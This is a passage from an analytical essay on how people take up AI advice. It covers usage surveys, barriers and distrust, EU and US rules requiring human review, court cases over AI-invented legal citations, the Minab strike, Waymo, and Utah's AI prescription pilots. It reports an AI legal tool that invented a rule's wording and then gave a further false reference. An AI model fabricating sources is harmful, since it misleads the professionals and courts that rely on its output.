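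Drafting and advice also overlap. A manager who asks a chatbot to summarise 40 job applications is asking for a draft, but what the summary leaves out may determine whom she interviews. A survey would probably record this as text generation, so the share of use that affects decisions could be larger than the share people describe as advice.

Half of the respondents in McKinsey's survey said AI helped them make better decisions, while 80 per cent said it made them more productive. Tinkoff and colleagues asked the respondents to judge their own work, and people can notice an hour saved on a report much more easily than they can tell whether a decision was right.

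People seem to be asking AI for more advice about their health. The consultancy EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets. In Canada, where the sample was 1,018, the share who had asked AI to diagnose symptoms rose from 16 to 21 per cent in a year. EY also puts the number of people who ask ChatGPT health questions at about 230 million a week, which would be roughly a fifth to a quarter of its users in 2026. That total includes people who ask for general information, such as how vaccines work, as well as those who ask for advice, such as whether to go to hospital.

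Some people now let AI act for them rather than just advise them. In the same survey, 13 per cent of Canadians said that in the previous six months they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention, and 8 per cent let it manage their finances and carry out banking tasks. Such delegation would raise the number of AI users without showing that anyone had become more willing to take advice.

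Even a perfect count of requests for advice would measure only consultation, not uptake.

### What people say holds them back

Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports why people avoided AI at organisations that made it available.

| Reason | Employees who never use AI | Employees who use it infrequently |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
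| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

A more capable model could persuade people who think AI cannot help them to use it, if they hear about the improvement. It would do little to persuade those who object on ethical grounds or like their current routine. These reasons overlap, though, because people who cite habit may never have had a good enough reason to change.

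Frequent use is also closely linked to how well AI fits existing systems and whether managers support it. At these organisations, 88 per cent of employees who strongly agreed that AI fitted well with their systems used it frequently, compared with 55 per cent of the rest. Among those who strongly agreed that their manager actively supported AI, 78 per cent used it frequently, compared with 44 per cent of the rest. This matches the organisational causes found in single firms, but the influence may run both ways, because people who use a tool every day have had time to fit it into their work.

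Interviews give more detail about professionals who are accountable for their decisions. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), Yu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 16 people in the United States who worked in medicine, law, journalism, or public health and welfare, or had worked closely with practitioners in those fields. The researchers asked why people choose to consult an AI tool regularly, and distinguished this from an organisation's decision to buy one and from a person's reliance on its output.

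Participants described four influences: their own background, what they thought of the AI, the consequences they might face, and the effects on others such as patients and employers. The personal consequences included lawsuits, lost licences and damaged reputations. One participant said judges might fear that a wrong decision based on AI would hurt them in a later election. Another, from medicine, did not want a system telling doctors what to do unless it also took over their liability.

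Some professionals fear being blamed for using AI, although the juror experiments suggest that doctors can face more blame for overriding its advice. A doctor who never opens the software leaves no record of overriding it, so she may think it safer to avoid the advice than to read it and disagree.

Yu and colleagues compared how different professions used the same kind of AI tool. Journalists, lawyers and public-sector staff used it to search and organise large sets of documents, but participants from medicine said doctors seldom did, even though reviewing patients' histories takes up much of their time. Doctors doubted that the tools were safe and did not know who would be liable for a missed detail, whereas journalists risked little more than a mild reprimand.

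Ease of checking also mattered. A public-health worker was comfortable asking AI for a spreadsheet formula because a wrong one visibly fails, whereas a wrong risk score does not. One legal expert pointed out that a defence lawyer can cross-examine a probation officer who predicts that a defendant will reoffend, but cannot question a score. Participants were more positive about chatbots, which let them ask follow-up questions much as they would with a colleague.

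Better models can remove some objections. A public-health worker once asked an AI system for a vaccine analogy suited to Black communities and got one about a bulletproof vest. When the worker recently repeated the request, the model no longer used that analogy. But a more accurate model would not solve the problems of participants who worried about liability or extra work.

Sixteen interviews cannot show how common any of these views is. Only two participants came from law. Yu and colleagues found some candidates through articles they had published about AI, so most participants probably had stronger opinions than their peers. Half used AI daily, compared with 16 per cent of US employees.

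### Does distrust keep people from using AI?

Use of AI can grow even when many people distrust it. In EY's survey, more Canadians were asking AI about their symptoms than a year before, although more than two-thirds of respondents worried about hackers breaching AI systems and fewer than half trusted governments or companies to protect the personal data in them. About seven in ten said human oversight remained essential.

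These answers contradict each other less than they seem to, because EY asked mainly about security and accountability rather than the quality of AI advice. A patient can believe that a chatbot gives good medical advice and still worry about who will read her messages. She might also want a doctor to check its diagnosis, which is a sensible condition and doesn't mean she will refuse to use it.

Distrust may limit the use of AI even while use is rising. Use might have grown faster if people had trusted AI more, and the new users may not be the people who distrust it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record both their trust and their use. Gallup found that non-users were much more likely than infrequent users to object on ethical grounds, which suggests that attitudes keep some people from using AI.

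Using AI may also lead people to trust it. In all four fields that Yu and colleagues studied, participants described views of AI becoming more positive as people gained experience with it. A survey could therefore find that people who trust AI use it more, even if trust did not lead them to start.

Experiments are a better test because they can vary how easy AI is to use while keeping the groups similar. The Behavioural Insights Team gave people UK government webpages and asked them questions about the content. When a chatbot filled the whole page, 53 per cent of people messaged it, compared with 31 and 26 per cent in two versions where it appeared in a small box in the corner. Random assignment should have made the groups equally trusting on average, so the layout probably caused the difference. The team also describes a pilot in hospital emergency departments, where prompts that included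 comparisons with colleagues raised use of an AI decision tool from 21 to 39 per cent.

Distrust based on experience deserves more respect. NDTV quotes a worker who tried AI for legal research and found that even tools built for lawyers invented information. She also worried that judges would sanction lawyers who cited false cases. If an employer persuaded her to use the same tools more, her work could get worse.

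In the City St George's experiment, people who preferred a human adviser were still influenced by AI advice once they saw it. Surveys of attitudes could therefore predict who opens the software but predict poorly how its advice then influences them.

### Why reported profits are flat

McKinsey's figure comes closest to measuring outcomes. In its 2025 survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported some effect on their organisation's operating profit (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), and 37 per cent did in 2026. With about 1,700 respondents a year, the true change could be anything from a fall of five percentage points to a rise of one, even if the samples were random.

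The figure counts respondents who report a gain of any size, so a company whose benefit from AI grows from 1 to 3 per cent of profit counts once in both years. But the share who credited AI with at least 5 per cent of profit and called its value significant also stayed flat, at about 6 per cent. Respondents, most of them executives or senior managers, gave their own estimates. McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so it benefits from the message that companies need to do more to profit from it.

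Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, which is consistent with small effects so far.

**Delay** is one possible explanation. Assuming the number of firms stayed about the same, the Census figures imply that at least three in ten of the firms using AI in November 2026 were not using it a year earlier. Recent adoption is a weaker explanation for McKinsey's sample, where nearly nine in ten respondents already worked at organisations that used AI regularly. But only 44 per cent said their organisation had begun to scale it across the business. Nearly three-quarters of the 6 per cent with the largest gains had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. Redesign takes time, which could delay gains, but well-run companies may also be better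 at both redesigning work and making money.

Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey predicted that AI would raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, but 60 per cent of firms expected no effect, so the average depends on an optimistic minority. Such forecasts have a mixed record. In 2023, US businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14 per cent, according to a government paper described by TechInformed. By late 2025, forecasts of use were close to the actual figures, but forecasts of effects were less accurate. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, while 14 per cent of the 2026 respondents said it had.

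Poor measurement could also hide real gains. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI made someone 50 per cent more productive during those hours, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 2 per cent, which a company would struggle to separate from the effects of changing prices and demand. Profit figures can also leave out benefits that go to others. If every insurer uses AI to assess claims more accurately, competition may force them to cut premiums, so customers gain while profits stay the same. The cost of running AI can also cancel out a benefit, and one in five of McKinsey's respondents said such costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

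The remaining possibility is **a real limit**, in which staff reject good advice or accept bad advice so often that better AI no longer improves their decisions. Profits would then be flat, but they would also be flat under the other two explanations.

A company with many branches could tell them apart by giving a better model to a random half of its branches and leaving the others with the old one. For several years, it would record each manager's first judgement, the AI's advice, the final decision and the result.

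| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Delay | Decisions and profits improve in the branches with the better model, but only after months or years |
| Poor measurement | Decisions improve soon, but profits do not visibly change |
| A real limit | The advice improves, but final decisions do not, even after several years |

If the records showed signs of a real limit, the company could let the AI decide some randomly chosen cases on its own. Better results in those cases would support the weak version of the plateau claim and count against the strong version for that kind of work, because the limit would come from having a person decide on the AI's advice.

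## Laws and cases that fix who makes the decision

The law may forbid a company from letting AI decide some cases without a person. Some laws require a person to make the decision, while others only require that a person can step in. If the way people use AI advice limits its value, a law that requires them to approve every decision keeps that limit in place.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's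 *Article 14*, the oversight rule will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It does not generally require them to approve each decision, so an employer could let software reject job applicants while a manager monitored the results. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

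Developers must also help the people in charge stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty will be hard to enforce. They add that the Act does not deal adequately with causes of the bias in a system's design and the setting where people use it, because it focuses on developers. For example, a recruiter with 30 seconds for each application can't check the software's ratings, even if its developer clearly warned her about automation bias. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who received a warning checked more but did not choose significantly better.

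The employer who let software reject applicants would also have to comply with an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

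Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employer pays someone just to click "approve" on every rejection. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

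Advice can therefore count as a decision in law if its recipients follow it closely enough. A bank that persuaded its loan officers to accept nearly all of an AI system's recommendations might make better loans, but it would find it harder to argue that the officers were deciding. Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is instead whether there was "meaningful human involvement". The Act also permits more automated decisions than the EU rule, provided that people can challenge them.

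### Decisions that US states reserve for clinicians

An August 2025 Illinois law on AI in therapy is stricter than Article 14. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling appointments, but may not let it conduct therapy with clients or make therapeutic decisions independently. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan the AI produces, however capable it becomes. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

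Under a California law passed in 2024, only a licensed clinician may deny health insurance coverage for care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. Insurers can therefore automate approvals but not these denials. A wrong denial could harm a patient, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

*The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), an overview by the law firm Holland & Knight, concludes that states are willing to let AI support care and sometimes deliver it, but expect licensed people to remain accountable. Several court cases have shown that making someone accountable does not ensure that they examine the advice.

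### Professionals who answered for AI's mistakes

In 2025, the High Court in London ruled in *Ayinde* that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI research. Blomfield, in *Synthetic Counsel and the Hallucination Defence*, describes courts in several countries moving from reluctantly tolerating AI-invented citations to holding lawyers strictly responsible for them, without letting them pass that responsibility on.

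The law firm Pinsent Masons fell short of this standard in 2026. It had asked the court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to others and to release him from liability for his work on them. A judge asked what power the court had to release the practitioner in cases where he was the liquidator. A junior solicitor asked an AI tool, which invented the wording of a rule, and the firm quoted that wording in a letter to the court. When the judge could not find the wording, the firm sent a second letter describing it as a summary of several real rules.

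The judgment in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) draws on 59 pages of the solicitor's conversations with the tool, an unusually full record of how a professional used AI advice. The tool had warned that it could not confirm the wording of the quoted rule and that checking would take only a few minutes. The solicitor removed the quotation marks and sent the letter nine minutes after the tool's last message. After the judge's query, the tool first gave another false reference. Once it had the real text of the rule, it reported that the quoted words did not exist and recommended admitting this frankly. The solicitor instead asked for a draft that explained the reference.

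In the terms used for experiments, the solicitor accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. More trust in the tool would have made the first mistake more likely, and less trust the second. The solicitor failed to tell right advice from wrong, although looking up the rule would have been enough to do so.

Under the firm's AI policy, staff were already accountable for work produced with AI and had to check it. Two more senior solicitors supervised the work but did not know that AI was involved and did not check the quotation. Mullen publicly admonished them and the firm, which had already reported itself to the solicitors' regulator. The junior solicitor had not given evidence, so the judge made no final findings of fact. Legal Cheek's *Pinsent Masons slammed by judge over junior lawyer's AI blunder* (2026) reports that the firm apologised and promised stronger oversight.

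Many other lawyers have made similar mistakes. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed nearly 600 AI errors involving lawyers by June 2026, and more than 460 had led to professional sanctions (Mondaq's *Bad Lawyering, Or The Tech's Fault?*). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by October.

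The threat of sanctions may still deter carelessness despite these counts, because more lawyers now use AI and nobody knows how many errors they catch before filing. The counts also leave out errors that are harder to detect than a false citation, such as a weak argument that a lawyer accepted because the AI made it sound convincing.

A client has also held a consultancy responsible for AI's mistakes in a report. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte Australia would refund part of its fee for a government report that had cost about A$440,000. An academic had found that the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, and said that the errors did not affect the report's recommendations.

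### Human approval and the Minab strike

Human approval may also have failed to prevent a more serious mistake. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

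Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. According to a June report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

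A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Approving each target could have taken longer than that, because several teams could have worked at once and commanders could have approved some targets earlier. But at that pace, it matters how long reviewers had for each target and how often they rejected one.

The disputed causes also suggest different remedies. If officers approved the target because they assumed the system was right, more time and a duty to check independently might have saved the children. If all the available intelligence still showed a military site, a careful officer could have made the same mistake, and the remedy would be newer intelligence. If commanders ignored a warning that the site was a school, the failure was in how people treated one another's advice. Until the findings are public, Minab is only a possible example of approval without real review.

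### What insurers will cover

Professionals who are liable for AI's mistakes usually rely on an insurer to pay, but some insurers want to exclude such claims. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large US insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude liabilities arising from AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays out if an AI system performs worse than the insurer expected from its initial assessment.

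An insurance exclusion for AI could make a clinic avoid the software even if it reduced mistakes. Suppose a clinic faces two claims a year, both insured. With the software it would face only one, but its policy would not cover that claim. Patients would be safer, but the clinic could be worse off. In the mock-jury studies, doctors were sometimes blamed less when they followed AI advice, but that would do little to help an uninsured clinic that still lost a case.

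Insurance could also encourage delegation if an insurer agreed to cover decisions an AI system made by itself. To set a price, the insurer would need to know how often the system made mistakes and how much they cost.

### Cars without drivers

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, has delegated driving decisions to its cars on a large scale. Passengers choose where to go but do not approve each turn or lane change. The company operates the cars and is responsible for how they drive. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to ticket.

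Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The company did the analysis itself, but a modest error in choosing comparable drivers would be unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Waymo's passengers cannot reject its software's driving choices, so improvements to the software take effect without anyone having to accept them. If the software instead advised a human driver, she would have a second or two to judge each suggestion, and much of the software's ability might go unused.

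Regulators can still limit what Waymo delegates. On 11 November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month, the company had issued two safety recalls, one without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

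The restriction is consistent with the crash figures. The average crash rate can be low despite a weakness in one unusual situation, and regulators dealt with that weakness by excluding one type of road.

### Code that engineers direct and review

AI's role in software development at the leading AI companies is closer to advice, at least formally, because engineers still direct and review the work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026).

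An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading new code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. Engineers must therefore be reading some of it faster, checking samples, or relying on automated tests and other AI systems. This means they delegate many of the smaller decisions, even if a person approves the finished work.

The volume of code is a poor measure of its value, because a longer program can be worse than a shorter one. But an increase this large would have been very difficult if line-by-line human review had strictly limited AI's usefulness. The engineers seem to have avoided such a limit by changing what they review.

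### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone furthest in delegating medical decisions to AI. Its regulators can suspend some licensing rules for a company that tests AI under agreed conditions. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

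The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process for renewing a prescription. The system verifies the patient's identity, examines a photograph of the current prescription and checks it against a national database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. The system sends renewals that meet clinical guidelines to a pharmacy and refers other cases to a doctor.

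In October, a second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which AI chooses among eight topical acne treatments (HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026)). Both pilots reduce doctors' involvement in stages.

| Doctors' involvement | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Review every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
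| Review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Check a monthly sample | 5 to 10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI itself and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor (Fortune, 2026). But seven months after its Utah pilot began, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The policy had therefore not yet been tested by a claim over a prescription that no doctor had approved.

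Results from the first five months are promising but limited. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed that request, which raised the share of recommendations approved by at least one doctor to 97 per cent. The 97 per cent figure overstates the system's performance, because a second opinion could turn a doubt into an approval but never the reverse. In the 28 per cent of cases where the AI did not approve a renewal, doctors thought it had been too cautious about three times in ten.

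The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem the AI failed to ask about. The state has started an independent review. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefit.

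It is also unclear who would be liable for a harmful renewal. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract. Patients can still sue, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says courts have not settled whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

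Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name even though no person writes them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls it a "moral crumple zone" when a person takes the blame for a system they barely control. If the named clinician never sees the prescription, holding them responsible would repeat the problem of approval without review.

In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned of only after the pilot started. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for continued physician oversight. Nolla met the board before starting its own pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

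### Moving the decision

These cases support an argument against the strong version of the plateau claim. The way people use advice limits how much a better AI can improve decisions only if the AI is restricted to giving advice. If an organisation lets the AI make the decision, that limit no longer applies.

The ceiling formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose the dermatologist's software improves from 90 to 98 per cent accuracy, but she still accepts 34 per cent of right advice and rejects 80 per cent of wrong advice.

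| Who decides | Accuracy with the old software | Accuracy with the new software | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist, with advice | 77.8% | 79.7% | 1.9 points |
| Software for a random half of moles, dermatologist for the rest | 83.9% | 88.9% | 5.0 points |
| Software for every mole | 90.0% | 98.0% | 8.0 points |

She uses advice equally poorly in the first two rows, but the clinic gains more than twice as much from the new software when it delegates half of the moles to it. The clinic could gain even more by delegating the moles that the software classifies most reliably, if it can identify them. In Amin and colleagues' model, automation also eventually outperforms assisted people, provided that the AI keeps gaining evidence.

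Delegating a decision to an AI helps only if the AI decides better than the person it replaces. At the Peruvian environmental agency, letting an algorithm assign cases reduced the share completed on time. The AI also has to be the one making the decision. If a doctor must approve every renewal, as in the first stage of the Utah pilots, the result still depends on how willing she is to accept good recommendations.

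People still decide what to delegate to software. A hospital board that distrusts accurate software might refuse to let it decide anything, and patients would lose the benefit just as they would if each doctor ignored its advice. But the board can make that choice once, after reviewing months of results, whereas a doctor has to judge each recommendation in a few minutes.

### What delegation could lose

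One objection is that people lose the chance to contest a decision when no human made it. A rejected borrower can ask a loan officer for reasons and point out something the officer overlooked. Article 22 is meant to preserve that chance by letting people demand human intervention, and an organisation could combine automated decisions with a right of appeal. Doctronic's agreement similarly lets patients ask for a doctor at any point and requires the system to log each step of its decisions.

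An appeal helps only people who know something went wrong. A patient will notice if the AI refuses her a refill, but she may not notice that it renewed a drug she should have stopped taking. The person who hears the appeal may also defer to the AI. Human decisions can be hard to contest too, as in Kentucky, where a judge could depart from the bail recommendation by writing "flight risk". A log and a fresh review by someone who has not seen the AI's answer might give people a better chance of contesting a decision than many have now.

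People may also lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the fall.

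That AI only gave advice, so keeping doctors in charge does not necessarily protect their skills. Full delegation could still be worse, because doctors would get no practice at all. A hospital could have them handle a random sample of cases without AI, which would also show whether the software still made better decisions than they did. This would reduce accuracy somewhat, but without the practice, the overseers required by Article 14 might eventually become unable to recognise an error.

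The objection about control is harder to answer. A fault in shared software can affect every car in a fleet, as when several Waymo cars entered the same construction closure, whereas a careless driver endangers the people nearby. But central control also makes such faults faster to correct than a bad habit shared by millions of human drivers, because a company can update or stop all its cars at once, and California could bar them from freeways with a single order.

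Stopping a system is practical only while people can manage without it. Waymo's passengers could take another route or another taxi. If a state let AI handle nearly all prescription renewals for ten years and clinics cut the staff who used to do them, suspending the system could leave patients without their medicine. Regulators would still have the legal power to suspend it, but might not dare to unless the state had kept enough clinicians to take over.
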